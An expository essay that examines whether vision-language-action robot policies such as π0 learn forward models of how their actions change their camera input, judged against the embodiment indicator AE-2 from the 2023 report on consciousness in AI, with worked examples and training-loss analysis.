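# Do vision-language-action robot policies contain forward models of their own actions' sensory effects?

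## The embodiment indicator and what a forward model is

A forward model takes the current state of a system and an action, and predicts the next state of the body or the next sensor readings. Engineers build forward models into planners and controllers, and many neuroscientists think that brains learn them. Someone who turns their head to the left roughly expects the scene to shift to the right. A robot with a forward model of its camera would predict the same shift, as a number or an image.

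Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, built on a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs motor commands. A standard way to train one is behaviour cloning, in which people steer the robot through a task while a computer logs images and actions, and the network then learns to reproduce the logged action for each logged image. This training penalises only wrong actions and doesn't require the network to predict what the camera will show afterwards. A VLA could therefore become skilled at manipulation without a forward model, or it could learn one because it helps. Newer policies generate video as well as actions, and for those it matters whether the predicted video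 depends on the action and whether the robot uses the prediction.

The question has some relevance outside robotics because of a proposal about machine consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) lists fourteen "indicator properties" to look for in an AI system. The paper adopts computational functionalism as a working hypothesis, the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. It then takes the main scientific theories of consciousness and restates what each requires as a property of a computation.

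The last item on the list, AE-2, concerns embodiment. A system meets it if it models "output-input contingencies", including at least some of the regular effects its outputs have on its inputs, and uses that model for perception or control. A robot's outputs are motor commands and its inputs are sensor readings, so the contingencies are the ways its movements change what it senses. A system could have such a model without using it for perception or control.

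### How the argument for the indicator runs

Butlin and colleagues begin by contrasting animals with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's labels don't affect which image it receives next, so it has no environment to interact with. Adding interaction and goals gives agency, but they think agency is not enough for embodiment. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It chose moves to win, and its moves changed the board it received next, but it had no location. An embodied system has a location that limits what it can sense and do. It usually has to control complicated limbs continuously, and its movements change its sensory input in direct and regular ways.

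Part of the case for linking forward models to consciousness comes from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who held that a conscious subject needs a perspective on the world. Having a perspective means that what the subject perceives depends systematically on what it does, and that the subject keeps track of this dependence. Butlin and colleagues explain how keeping track helps a moving agent, whose input can change because something in the environment moved, because the agent moved itself, or because something pushed it. An agent that has learned how its own movements affect its input can predict that part of the change and attribute the rest to the world. It can also recognise a push, which changes its input in the way movement does but without a motor command. In doing so, it implicitly distinguishes a self that moves from the surroundings it moves in, which is roughly what Hurley meant by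 a perspective.

A second strand comes from the sensorimotor theory of perception. *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001) proposes that seeing is a way of exploring the scene rather than having an internal picture of it. On this view, seeing requires mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory stimulation changes with movement. Some of these rules depend on the sense organ. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eye rotates and goes blank during a blink, but neither movement changes what we hear. Other rules depend on the object. For example, turning a pitcher can hide its handle behind its body. If the theory is right, conscious perception requires learning how one's outputs affect one's inputs and using that knowledge in perception.

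Butlin and colleagues point out that AlphaGo had a forward model, since it searched through possible moves by computing the position each would lead to. Having a model of what its outputs do therefore cannot be enough to make a system embodied, and they suggest some further distinguishing features. One is that the model represents direct and systematic effects of movement on the senses, whereas in Go the opponent's reply may alter every input. This seems to be a difference of degree, because a robot working beside people also receives input that others have altered. The other features concern how the system uses the model, and they seem to matter more. An embodied system can use the model in perception, to separate changes it caused from external ones, and in motor control, to steer a body with many joints while it is moving.

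### Forward models in the study of movement

The point about motor control rests on work in neuroscience. Miall and Wolpert, in *Forward models for physiological motor control*, define a forward model as a representation of the motor system that uses the system's current state and the motor command to predict the system's next state. One reason to think an animal needs a forward model is sensory delay. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan explain that sensory signals come back too late to guide a rapid movement, and that a forward model can estimate the movement's outcome before they arrive.

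To make that estimate, the predictor needs the motor command as an input. The usual proposal is that it receives an efference copy, a duplicate of the command, while the original goes to the muscles. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe two comparisons that the copy makes possible. Before the movement, the brain can compare the predicted outcome with the desired one and adjust the command. Afterwards, it can compare the predicted sensation with the actual one and discount the part that the movement caused, which is the standard explanation of why people struggle to tickle themselves.

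Some people who have lost an arm have a phantom limb that they feel they can move. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the brain still issues commands, the forward model still predicts movement from them, and the patient experiences the prediction. Over time, many patients lose the ability to move the phantom. On this account, the forward model has gradually corrected itself because no movement followed the commands. The explanation is speculative, but it illustrates that a forward model's predictions depend on the command and change in response to error, and both features matter for robots.

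The review *Active sensing without efference copy* (2016) criticises the concept of the efference copy and proposes instead that the nervous system perceives receptor signals relative to a reference value that it sets. Good control also does not always need prediction. Campbell, Lin and Krapp (2025), in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, describe the ordinary feedback controller, which senses the current state, subtracts it from the desired state and issues a command to reduce the difference, without computing what the command will do.

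O'Regan and Noë, however, doubt part of this picture. Vision scientists had long assumed that the brain uses a signal about eye position to shift each new retinal image, so that the world looks still when the eyes move. O'Regan and Noë reply that measurements show this signal to be badly inaccurate. It would have to report a movement up to 200 milliseconds before the eye starts, and it becomes accurate only about a second after the eye has stopped. They also think the brain doesn't need to make this correction, because seeing an object as stationary just is knowing how its image would shift if one moved one's eyes. Two of the sources supporting AE-2 therefore disagree about whether the brain corrects its input for eye movements, and the same disagreement arises over what should count as a model.

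### Why a virtual body can qualify, and what qualifying would show

Butlin and colleagues deliberately left any mention of a body out of AE-2. Their working hypothesis is computational functionalism, which implies that two systems performing the same computations do not differ in consciousness, whatever their surroundings. A system whose outputs have no effect on its inputs could, by an enormous coincidence, receive exactly the inputs it would have received if they did. Its computations could then match those of a real robot. A condition that required real causal contact with a world would distinguish the two systems, and so would conflict with the hypothesis.

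They therefore word the indicator "narrowly", so that it refers only to what goes on inside the system. The system must have and use a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, and it would still qualify if the regularities it had learned were flukes. A system controlling an avatar in a simulator can thus count as embodied. A physical robot arm does not by itself count towards meeting the indicator, which matters more for VLAs, though they do not dwell on it.

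Other researchers would disagree. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as decisive. One level is the coupled system of organism and environment. The indicators they list there include being subject to real physical constraints such as delay, noise and resistance, and they note that a simulation may not suffice. So whether a policy that has only controlled a simulated arm could qualify depends on the theory one starts from.

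According to Butlin and colleagues, systems with more of the indicators, which include AE-2, are better candidates for consciousness. They decline to endorse the underlying theories' stronger claims about necessary and sufficient conditions. They add that the indicators differ in how much they raise the probability of consciousness, and that some may be necessary while adding little on their own. A follow-up article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also treats indicators as a way to inform one's degree of belief. McClelland objects even to this in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024). He argues that we should withhold judgement about an AI with every property on the 2023 list, including AE-2, because the evidence behind the theories comes from living organisms and doesn't show whether the same functions would produce experience in something else.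 Whether a given robot has a forward model is a question about its computations, so it is still worth asking if McClelland is right.

### Forward, inverse and passive prediction

A forward model gives p(o'|o,a), the probability of each possible next observation o' given the present observation o and the action a. It can give these probabilities even for actions that the robot never takes.

An inverse model instead gives p(a|o,o'), the probability of each action given the observations before and after it. Given a desired future observation in place of an actual one, it yields a command for getting there, which is how motor neuroscientists usually use the term. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* notes that if an inverse model converts a desired trajectory into a command, a forward model converts that command back into the desired trajectory.

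Passive prediction leaves the action out. It gives p(o'|o), the probability of the next observation given the present one alone. A network that continues a video clip from its first frame does this. Passive prediction and forward modelling are easy to confuse, and a line of probability theory shows why. Let π(a|o) be the probability that whoever controlled the robot during data collection chose action a on seeing o. Then

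p(o'|o) = Σₐ p(o'|o,a) π(a|o).

The passive prediction is an average of the forward model's predictions, weighted by how often the controller took each action. If the controller always took the same action in the same situation, the passive prediction equals the forward model's prediction for that action. A passive predictor can therefore be perfect on recordings of a consistent demonstrator and contain no information about what any other action would have done.

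Bayes' rule connects the inverse model to the same quantities:

p(a|o,o') = p(o'|o,a) π(a|o) / p(o'|o).

An inverse model therefore contains some knowledge of how actions affect observations. It can be used to tell which of two actions makes a given future image more likely, but it can't generate that image, o', which has to be supplied as an input. Behaviour cloning trains a copy of π(a|o), the demonstrator's distribution over actions given the current observation, so it trains none of the three.

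### A camera that pans

Suppose a robot is watching a cup, and each degree its camera turns to the right shifts the image of a stationary object by −10 pixels, where negative means left. If the robot commands a 3-degree turn to the right, a forward model predicts a shift of −30 pixels. If the cup's image shifts by −22 pixels instead, the difference between observation and prediction is −22 − (−30) = +8, so the cup's own movement shifted its image 8 pixels to the right. Without the prediction, the −22 could equally come from a stationary cup and a turn of 2.2 degrees, or from a moving cup and a camera that never turned.

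The same subtraction also detects a push. If someone knocks the camera 1 degree to the right while no command is in force, the forward model predicts no shift, but the entire image moves by −10. The error is the same for everything in view, which indicates that the camera moved, since a moved cup would change only part of the image.

A passive predictor trained only on recordings from a robot that turned its camera exactly 3 degrees each time would learn that images shift by −30 pixels. On more recordings of the same kind, its predictions would match the forward model's to the pixel. It would even get the cup's own movement right, because −22 minus −30 is still +8. But if the robot turned its camera by 1 degree, a stationary wall would shift by −10 pixels while the passive predictor still gave −30. A robot that relied on that prediction would wrongly register the wall as having moved 20 pixels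 to the right. Accuracy on data from the robot's usual behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two predictors, so a test has to change the action.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, make a related point with an example from Goddu and colleagues. A system that has watched enough traffic lights can predict the order of green, yellow and red without having learned how to change the sequence, say by pressing the button at a crossing. Rafiee and Sutton regard predicting a sequence and being able to change it as different in kind, which seems right for the purpose of AE-2. The indicator concerns how a system's inputs depend on its outputs, and a predictor that never receives the outputs cannot represent that dependence.

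### Two readings of the condition

So far, "model" has meant something that computes an expected outcome. AE-2 can also be read using a looser sense of the word, and our conclusion about ordinary VLAs may depend on which sense we use.

On the strict reading, the system must compute a prediction of its action's effects at run time, and perception or control must then use that prediction. In the camera example, the machine must contain a quantity that corresponds to −30, varies with the commanded angle, and affects what the machine does next. This quantity doesn't have to be in a separate module or take the form of a picture.

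On the permissive reading, practical know-how stored in the network's weights is enough. For example, a simpler robot might only have to keep the cup in the centre of the image, which it does by turning its camera a tenth of a degree towards the cup for each pixel the cup drifts. If the cup drifts 8 pixels to the right, the robot turns the camera 0.8 degrees to the right. It never computes an expected shift, but the factor of one tenth is right only for a camera that moves the image 10 pixels per degree. The robot's disposition to turn by the right amount therefore contains this fact about its camera.

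Much of the vocabulary of Butlin and colleagues points to the strict reading. They say that the output-input model might also be called a "transition model" or a "forward model". In their account of perspective, the agent predicts the sensory consequences of its actions, and in their account of motor control, it compares an expected limb position with feedback. They also say that we might know a network had learned by trial and error to control a virtual body successfully, but not know whether it relied on a learned model of output-input contingencies. To find out, we would have to look at the information encoded in its hidden layers. On this view, we can't infer a forward model from skill alone, but a network could have one that nobody designed and that exists only as a pattern of activations.

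By contrast, Butlin and colleagues summarise the sensorimotor theorists as describing "implicit, practical sensorimotor knowledge", and O'Regan and Noë stress that perceivers cannot in general state the rules they have mastered. They give the example of a missile guidance system. When the missile turns left, the target's image moves right, and a working system is "tuned to" such relationships in that it handles them properly while tracking. This is very similar to the robot with the cup. They also quote the philosopher Gilbert Ryle on a man looking at a thimble, who is ready to anticipate how it will look from elsewhere, "though he need not actually anticipate". On that view, a perceiver can have the relevant knowledge while computing no prediction.

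One worry about the permissive reading is that it admits almost anything. Even a thermostat could be described as having mastered the effect of heating on its thermometer. O'Regan and Noë do allow that a broken guidance system has "a kind of ineffectual mastery", but they impose conditions that a thermostat would struggle to meet. The perceiver must be using its mastery now, in its dealings with the object, rather than merely storing it. It must also register departures from the rules. For example, people wearing a new glasses prescription see distortions for a while when they move their heads, because the usual relation between movement and image no longer holds.

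A robot can track the cup well without meeting this second condition. Suppose the cup-tracking robot has a new lens that moves the image 12 pixels per degree. The cup drifts 8 pixels, the robot turns 0.8 degrees as before, and the image moves 9.6 pixels, which is a fifth too far. On the next frame the robot detects a small error in the other direction and corrects it. Within a few frames the cup is back in the centre, but nothing in the robot has registered that the relation between turning and seeing has changed. A robot with a forward model would have found every object in view off from its predicted position by the same 1.6 pixels. So a policy that recovers smoothly from a disturbance may still not satisfy a permissive reading that is faithful to O'Regan and Noë.

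The strict reading also has a problem. If O'Regan and Noë are right that perceivers need not actually anticipate, then it requires something that conscious animals may often do without, and their theory no longer supports it. Rafiee and Sutton mention robots and programs from the 1980s and 1990s that behaved competently through tight loops of perception and action with no explicit model of the world, and they count this in the approach's favour. On balance the 2023 text fits the strict reading better, but by its own account its descriptions contain ambiguities that emerge only when someone applies them. It seems fairest to judge each robot on both readings and note when the results differ.

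Chandaria and colleagues offer a formulation that draws on both. To show that a system has mastered its sensorimotor contingencies, they would want evidence that it can anticipate how its actions will change its input, that it is surprised when the contingencies are violated, and that practical knowledge of how things behave under interaction grounds its perceptual discriminations. They treat these features as raising one's credence on a particular family of theories, and explicitly not as necessary conditions. Surprise here can be a measurable error signal, like the 1.6 pixels that appear all over the image after the change of lens, and need not involve any feeling. That makes it a useful addition to AE-2, because an experimenter can deliberately change how commands affect the image and look for a response.

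### The four questions

For any robot policy, the two parts of AE-2 and the distinctions above come down to four questions.

1. Does the system predict future sensory input? The prediction might be an image, a compressed code for an image, or a joint position. If there is none, the strict reading fails at once and only practical know-how is left to consider.
2. Would the prediction change if the action changed? This separates a forward model from passive prediction. The best evidence comes from holding the observation fixed, supplying different actions and comparing each prediction with what then happens.
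3. Does the system separate change that the robot causes from other change? Butlin and colleagues give this as one characteristic use of the model, so a system could satisfy AE-2 without it by using the model in motor control. It is, however, the part most closely tied to Hurley's idea of a perspective.
4. Does perception or control use the prediction at run time? Developers sometimes train a network to predict images because this improves its internal representations, and then switch the predictor off before the robot does any work. Such a robot might still satisfy the permissive reading. To satisfy the strict one, some expectation about the outcome of its action has to be computed while the robot is working, and has to make a difference to what it perceives or does.

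## How PaLM-E, the virtual rodent and AdA were first assessed

Butlin and colleagues applied AE-2 to three systems in the 2023 report that introduced it. PaLM-E is a language model that directs a robot, the virtual rodent is a simulated rat, and AdA is an agent that moves through a virtual 3D world. None is a modern VLA, and the verdicts are now mostly of historical interest, but the reasoning is still useful because it shows how Butlin and colleagues meant the indicator to work.

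Butlin and colleagues read "perception or control" quite narrowly. It includes separating self-caused from external change and adjusting a movement under way, but not planning of the kind AlphaGo did. They knew of few systems that met this standard. To meet it, a network that predicts video from a robot's actions would also have to interpret the changes that the actions don't explain. Engineers had used learned forward models to operate drones and other robots, but it was uncertain whether those models were used for control or only for planning.

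Their one good example was Friedrich and colleagues' 2021 system, which controlled simple simulated bodies using delayed sensory input. It estimated the body's current state by combining a forward model's output with the delayed signals through a Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing a prediction against a measurement.

Planning and control may be hard to separate in practice. Some robots compare the predicted outcomes of possible plans, carry out only the first movement of the best one, and repeat this several times a second. This is planning, but it also adjusts movements while they are under way.

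### PaLM-E

PaLM-E takes in text and images and outputs text. To move a robot, it needs a separate policy that turns a written instruction and camera video into low-level movements. A person sets the task, PaLM-E writes a plan, the policy carries it out, and PaLM-E can revise the plan when new images arrive. PaLM-E learned to predict the next word fragment in text written by people, and the policy learned to imitate people steering a robot.

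Butlin and colleagues think it natural to call the complete system an embodied agent, since it makes plans and moves a body through rooms that it shares with people. But both components learned by imitation rather than from their own successes and failures, so the system arguably imitates planning and visually guided movement without really doing either. Butlin and colleagues also find it hard to see how the system could have acquired a forward model. The two components were trained separately, so the system never encountered the effects of its own outputs during training. Little in the training environments moved unless the robot moved it, so the system also had no need to distinguish changes it caused from other changes.

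An arm responds to a command in the same way whoever issues it, so recordings of a person steering the arm contain evidence of how commands change the image. This seems to weaken the argument that a policy trained by imitation can't learn a forward model because it never encounters the effects of its own outputs. However, imitation lacks a training objective that uses this evidence.

They think the best case for embodiment is the policy considered on its own. It receives some recent video as well as the latest frame, so it could in principle detect when things are not going as expected. For example, if the instruction is to push a block east and the block moves north, the policy might detect the mismatch and correct its push, much as people are thought to do with a forward model.

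They object that the policy learns which images tend to follow which, and how to respond to them, but not how its commands affect the images it receives. It can compare the present frame with past frames, but it can't also take its past commands into account. This amounts to passive prediction conditioned on an instruction. For example, when people try to push a block east, it nearly always goes east, so a block going north is unexpected whatever the policy commanded.

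The policy might partly get around this, because the camera can usually see the arm. Frames of a gripper moving east while the block slides north show roughly what the robot did. But they don't show the command the robot was given. The frames would look much the same if someone else moved the arm east, so the policy could not tell that movement from its own. Butlin and colleagues say only that the policy does not definitively lack agency or embodiment.

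Of the systems they assessed, this policy is closest to a VLA, since it learned to map images and an instruction to motor commands by behaviour cloning. By their reasoning, a VLA that received only the current frame would be a weaker candidate because it could not compare the present with the past, while one that also received its own past commands would be a stronger candidate.

### The virtual rodent

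Merel and colleagues built the virtual rodent in 2019. Its simulated body follows the anatomy of a laboratory rat and has 38 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The controller is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. It takes in images and proprioception (signals about the body's own state) and outputs movement commands. One part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. The whole network learned four tasks by reinforcement learning, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to reward.

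Butlin and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning is enough for agency, because the system learns to select outputs by their contribution to a goal. They also think the virtual rodent's architecture is plausibly sufficient for a forward model. Its memory can hold recent commands and sensations, and the network could use these to predict what it will sense next.

The first assessors doubted whether the virtual rodent had any reason to learn a forward model. Its environment was static apart from its own effects on it, and the tasks seemed solvable with a small set of stock movements such as running, jumping and rearing. Analysis of the trained system suggested that it had learned such a set, and these movements may need little sensory correction once they start. A body this complicated can presumably stumble even in a static world, so feedback was probably of some use. But a system can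 use feedback without making predictions, as the cup-tracking robot does.

### AdA

AdA, short for "adaptive agent", controls a much simpler virtual body. It receives sensory input, task instructions and a record of the last few hundred time steps, including its own actions and rewards. A Transformer encodes this history and passes it to a recurrent network, which learns to predict future actions, rewards and values (the total reward to expect from a given point on). DeepMind trained AdA by reinforcement learning on a very wide range of increasingly difficult tasks. AdA learned to adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people do, using only its memory, with no change to its weights.

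Butlin and colleagues again treat AdA's training method as sufficient for agency, but they are more hesitant about embodiment. Some tasks involve cooperating with another agent, so AdA does not cause every change in its environment, but the tasks emphasise finding strategies rather than coordinating a difficult body. AdA is explicitly trained to make predictions from sequences in which its inputs and outputs alternate, which supports the case for embodiment. They conclude that AdA may be the most likely of the three to count as embodied, although PaLM-E has a physical robot and the rodent has a far more complex body.

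The ranking seems reasonable, but the case for AdA is weaker than the word "predict" suggests. AdA's stated prediction targets are actions, values and rewards, not images. Because reward is one of its inputs, a reward prediction that varies with its actions models how one input depends on its outputs. But very different views can bring the same reward. In an empty room, for example, an avatar might earn nothing whether it turns left or right, though it would see different things. AdA may have learned to anticipate views because this helps it to predict rewards, but the objective doesn't require it. Butlin and colleagues also don't identify a point at which AdA uses its predictions to interpret what it sees or to steer its avatar.

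### Does interaction favour a forward model more than imitation does?

The verdicts give systems that learn by interacting with an environment an advantage over systems that imitate. There is a good reason for this. Suppose a policy sees one observation at a time and learns by behaviour cloning from recorded pairs of an observation oᵢ and an action aᵢ. A typical training loss is

L = −Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|oᵢ),

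which is low when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. Because the loss is a sum, someone could shuffle all the pairs into random order without changing it. It therefore carries no information about which observation followed which action, and that is exactly what a forward model has to capture. Shuffling would ruin reinforcement learning, which has to link an action to the rewards that come after it.

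Trial and error also tends to produce more informative data, because a learner varies its actions more than a consistent demonstrator does. Human demonstrations still contain some variation, since operators hesitate, overshoot and correct themselves.

However, learning by interaction doesn't require a forward model either. Model-based reinforcement learning builds a model of how outputs lead to later inputs and rewards. Model-free reinforcement learning is sensitive to the same relationships, as Butlin and colleagues note, but it can succeed just by learning which actions tend to lead to reward. If an engineer rewards the cup-tracking robot for keeping the cup centred, it could learn the rule of a tenth of a degree per pixel by trial and error. A second robot could learn the same rule by copying a person who follows it. The two finished robots would be identical, although only the first learned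 from the consequences of its actions.

The demands of the task may matter more than the training method. Suppose camera images arrive one step late and the cup is 30 pixels to the right of centre. The robot turns 3 degrees, which centres the cup, but the next image was taken before the turn and still shows the cup 30 pixels off. If the robot responds only to that image, it turns another 3 degrees and leaves the cup 30 pixels to the left. It would then keep swinging from side to side. Smaller turns would reduce the swing but make the robot slow. To be both quick and steady, it has to remember its last command and subtract the expected 30-pixel shift from the offset in the image, which shows that no further turn is needed.

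An imitator could also learn this if its inputs included its past commands and its demonstrator handled the delay well. So interaction makes a forward model somewhat more likely, mainly by supplying varied data and an objective that depends on the consequences of actions. It makes a forward model much more likely when the task is hard to do well without prediction, which was probably not true of the rodent's tasks or AdA's.

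### Why someone has to look inside

The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems* reported that agents like these meet the conditions if training leads them to learn appropriate models relating actions to perceptions and rewards. Whether training did so is an empirical question, and Butlin and colleagues warn that a system's architecture, training and behaviour may not be enough to answer it.

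Architecture only limits what a network could compute. For example, the virtual rodent's memory can store its last command, but the trained weights might ignore it. Neither the training objective nor competent behaviour shows whether a network has a forward model. A network with a set of good habits instead could earn the same reward, and Rafiee and Sutton describe some early systems, including the 1987 program Pengi, as competent without an explicit world model.

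Even with a delayed camera, a robot's behavior leaves some doubt about what it computes. One robot might predict where the cup will appear in the image, get zero, and stay still. Another might take the 3-degree turn that the late image calls for and subtract the 3-degree turn it has just made. Both always issue the same command, but only the first represents a future position in the image. It is debatable whether the second robot's remembered turn counts as a prediction on the strict reading of AE-2, but to debate that we would first need to know which computation the robot performs.

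Determining whether a trained network contains a forward model requires examining its internal activations. A researcher could test whether the activations encode the next sensory input, whether the encoded value changes when the motor command changes, and whether altering that value changes what the robot does. The last test is needed because a network can encode information that it never uses.

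Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that outside researchers cannot closely inspect the newest AI models, and that findings about last year's open models may not apply to this year's. They are writing mainly about language models, but researchers would face the same difficulty with any robot policy whose developer keeps the weights private.

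### Later assessments

Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of a modern VLA. The 2025 follow-up by Butlin and others in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* does not appear to contain one.

*Position Paper* (2024) comes fairly close, though it assesses its own proposal. It describes "Agent AI", which predicts actions from language, sensory input and a history of its actions, and discusses it in light of the 2023 indicators of agency and embodiment. It claims that Agent AI fulfils agency by generating goal-directed actions, but AE-1, the agency indicator, also requires learning from feedback. The complete PaLM-E system also generates goal-directed actions, yet Butlin and colleagues doubted that it was an agent. Access to past actions would answer one of their objections to PaLM-E's policy, but it only gives a system the opportunity to learn a forward model.

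Broader assessments have so far focused on other systems. Shiller and colleagues combine 206 indicators, most of which they score by asking experts how likely a system is to have each property. They report results for 2024 language models, chickens, humans and ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, but not for any robot. Chandaria and colleagues assess a human, a fly, a thermostat and two interpretations of current language models. They also comment on robots in general, which they think come closer than language models to a continuous two-way link between sensing and acting, though they call this link "often impoverished".

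Another of their indicators is a developmental history, in which a system's abilities grow out of increasingly complex engagement with a real environment rather than training on a static dataset. A VLA trained only on recorded demonstrations would lack this history even if it controlled a physical robot and had an excellent forward model, so this requirement differs from AE-2. AdA did develop through increasingly difficult interaction, but in a simulation, which Chandaria and colleagues suspect may not be enough.

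## π0, which chooses a block of actions from one observation

π0, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, receives only the latest images, whereas PaLM-E's low-level policy received some recent video. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained it on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, and it learned to fold laundry, clear tables and assemble boxes. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey by Kadam and Parsa (2026), describes π0's way of generating actions as the current default in frontier systems. π0 is therefore a good standard example of a reactive policy, which maps its current input to actions without an explicit step that simulates their effects.

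### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with two or three camera images, an instruction and the robot's current joint angles. The images and instruction go into PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The joint angles go into the "action expert", a second set of 300 million parameters trained from scratch for π0. Together they form one transformer, and at every layer the action expert can use what PaliGemma computes about the scene.

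π0 then produces an action chunk of 50 consecutive commands. Each command has 18 slots, enough for two arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a moving torso, so the network generates 900 numbers at once. It does this by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they resemble a chunk from the training data. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction and rate at which every number should change.

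For example, the human operator's recorded command for one of the 900 numbers might be 3. During training, the computer draws a random number, say −1, and blends the two. Halfway between them, the blend is 1. The network receives the blend and the observation, and has to output the velocity that leads from the random number to the command, which is 3 − (−1) = 4. At run time there is no recorded command, so the computer starts from a random number, say −1 again. The network outputs a velocity, the computer adds a tenth of it to the number, and the process repeats. If the network outputs 4 every time, ten steps of 0.4 bring the number to 3.

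Each of these ten steps adjusts all 50 commands together, and the robot carries out none of the commands until the last step is done. The steps therefore don't simulate the arm's movement through time.

The whole calculation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Most of the robots run at 50 commands a second. They carry out the first 25 actions, discard the other 25 and take new images. Two types of arm run at 20 commands a second and carry out 16 actions. The policy gets no new images while the robot carries out these actions.

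| | 50 Hz robots | 20 Hz robots |
|---|---|---|
| Time that 50 actions would cover | 1.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Actions carried out per chunk | 25 | 16 |
| Time acting without new images | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Age of the images when the last action starts | 0.55 s | 0.82 s |
| Longest delay before responding to a change | 0.65 s | 0.95 s |

The last two rows assume that the robot waits while the network computes. The final row uses a formula from *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) for the worst case, in which something changes just after the cameras take their images. The network finishes computing, the robot carries out the whole chunk, and the network computes again before any action can take the change into account. For a 50 Hz robot, this delay is 73 + 500 + 73 = 646 milliseconds.

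"Open-loop" here describes the policy, not the motors. In π0.5, π0's successor, the commands are target positions, and simple feedback controllers drive the joints towards them. If a joint lags behind its target, its controller pushes harder. But if the cup slides away, the policy doesn't adjust its commands until it receives the next images.

### What the training loss covers

Write A for a recorded chunk, ε for the random noise and τ for the progress from noise (0) to finished chunk (1). The blend is A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, and the loss is

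L = E ‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²,

where v is the network's velocity, o is the observation and E is an average over the data, the noise and τ. The *π0* paper prints the target as ε − A, which would move the numbers away from the recorded chunk under its own integration rule. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the consistent sign used here.

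The loss compares two directions in the space of action chunks. The observation is only an input, and the next observation, o', does not appear at all. A network could therefore reach the lowest possible loss without containing any estimate of what the cameras will show next.

Shuffling the training examples would not change the loss, just as in behaviour cloning of single actions. But each π0 example contains 50 actions in order, so the model has to learn which actions follow others. It does not have to learn which images follow those actions.

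The architecture also restricts where an estimate of an action's effects could form. Information can flow from the images and instruction to the actions but not back, so PaliGemma's representation of the scene is the same whatever chunk the network is generating. The computer can therefore process the images once and reuse the result for all ten steps. If π0 estimates a particular action's effects, it must do so in the action expert, at the positions that hold the actions, and finding out whether it does would take a probe.

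### No record of past commands

π0 receives no earlier images and none of its earlier actions. Of the old image, the new image and the command that the robot with the panning camera used to tell its own movement from the cup's, π0 has only the new image.

One observation may be enough for many tasks. A wrist camera's image and the current joint angles often show where the cup is well enough for the robot to reach for it. But π0 can't detect whether the cup has moved since the last chunk, or whether someone has pushed the arm. A push moves the joints away from where the last command sent them, but π0 has no record of that command, so it continues from the new position. By Butlin and colleagues' reasoning, this makes π0 a weaker candidate than PaLM-E's policy.

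Most VLAs share this limitation. Kadam and Parsa call them "effectively Markovian", meaning that they choose actions from the present observation alone. They say developers avoid longer histories because these take more computation to process and because a policy may learn to rely on cues that don't cause the correct action. For example, an operator's command is usually close to the one a fiftieth of a second earlier, so a network that receives its previous command could get a low loss by repeating it and making little use of the images. Past commands, which a forward model needs as input, can therefore make a policy trained by imitation worse.

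Physical Intelligence's later models only partly change this. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that still receives only the current images and the robot's configuration, though the configuration now includes the speed of the wheeled base. Before generating a chunk, the model predicts what to do next by writing a short subtask such as "pick up the plate". The loss covers only text and actions. The last stage of training kept only successful episodes under a certain length, which removes many examples of what happens when a movement goes wrong.

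*MEM* (2026) adds a memory of past camera frames and joint angles to π0.6, the next model. In the experiments, the memory reached back as far as 54 seconds. A policy with this memory can detect that the cup has moved and work out how the arm moved between frames. But joint angles show where the arm went, not where the policy sent it. The two are usually close, but they differ when something blocks or pushes the arm, which is when a robot would most need the command to tell its own movement from an external one. The training data also included recordings of policies controlling robots, so a model in this line can now learn from the effects of a policy's actions as well as a person's. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds images of subgoals from a separate world model.

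### Does choosing twenty actions ahead require anticipation?

ACT, a 2023 system that learned fine two-handed skills from 50 demonstrations, introduced chunking to this line of work. Kadam and Parsa say that chunking reduces compounding error. Errors compound because a small mistake takes the policy into situations the demonstrations cover less well, where it is likely to make a bigger one. In a 20-second task at 50 Hz, a policy that picks one action at a time makes 1,000 choices, whereas π0 makes about 40.

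*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that a policy responds less to new information when it carries out more of each chunk, but is more likely to switch strategies midway when it carries out less. For instance, it might start going over an obstacle and then try to go under it. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) uses the term "open-loop blind spot" for the policy's failure to use new images that are available during a chunk.

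This seems to count against π0 under AE-2, but chunking also suggests an argument in its favour. Suppose the twentieth action in a block closes the gripper. That is right only if the first nineteen have brought the gripper to the cup. A policy that chose one action at a time could use a new observation to check this, but π0 chooses the twentieth action before the first is carried out. So it seems to need some expectation of where the arm will be.

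The argument can be made more precise. Suppose the human operator chose each action from what was visible at that moment. Then in the recordings

p(a₂₀|o₁, a₁…a₁₉) = Σ p(o₂₀|o₁, a₁…a₁₉) π(a₂₀|o₂₀),

where the sum runs over every possible observation o₂₀ at the moment of the twentieth action. The left side is part of what π0 learns, since it has to generate chunks whose later actions fit their earlier ones. The first factor on the right looks like a forward model run for nineteen steps.

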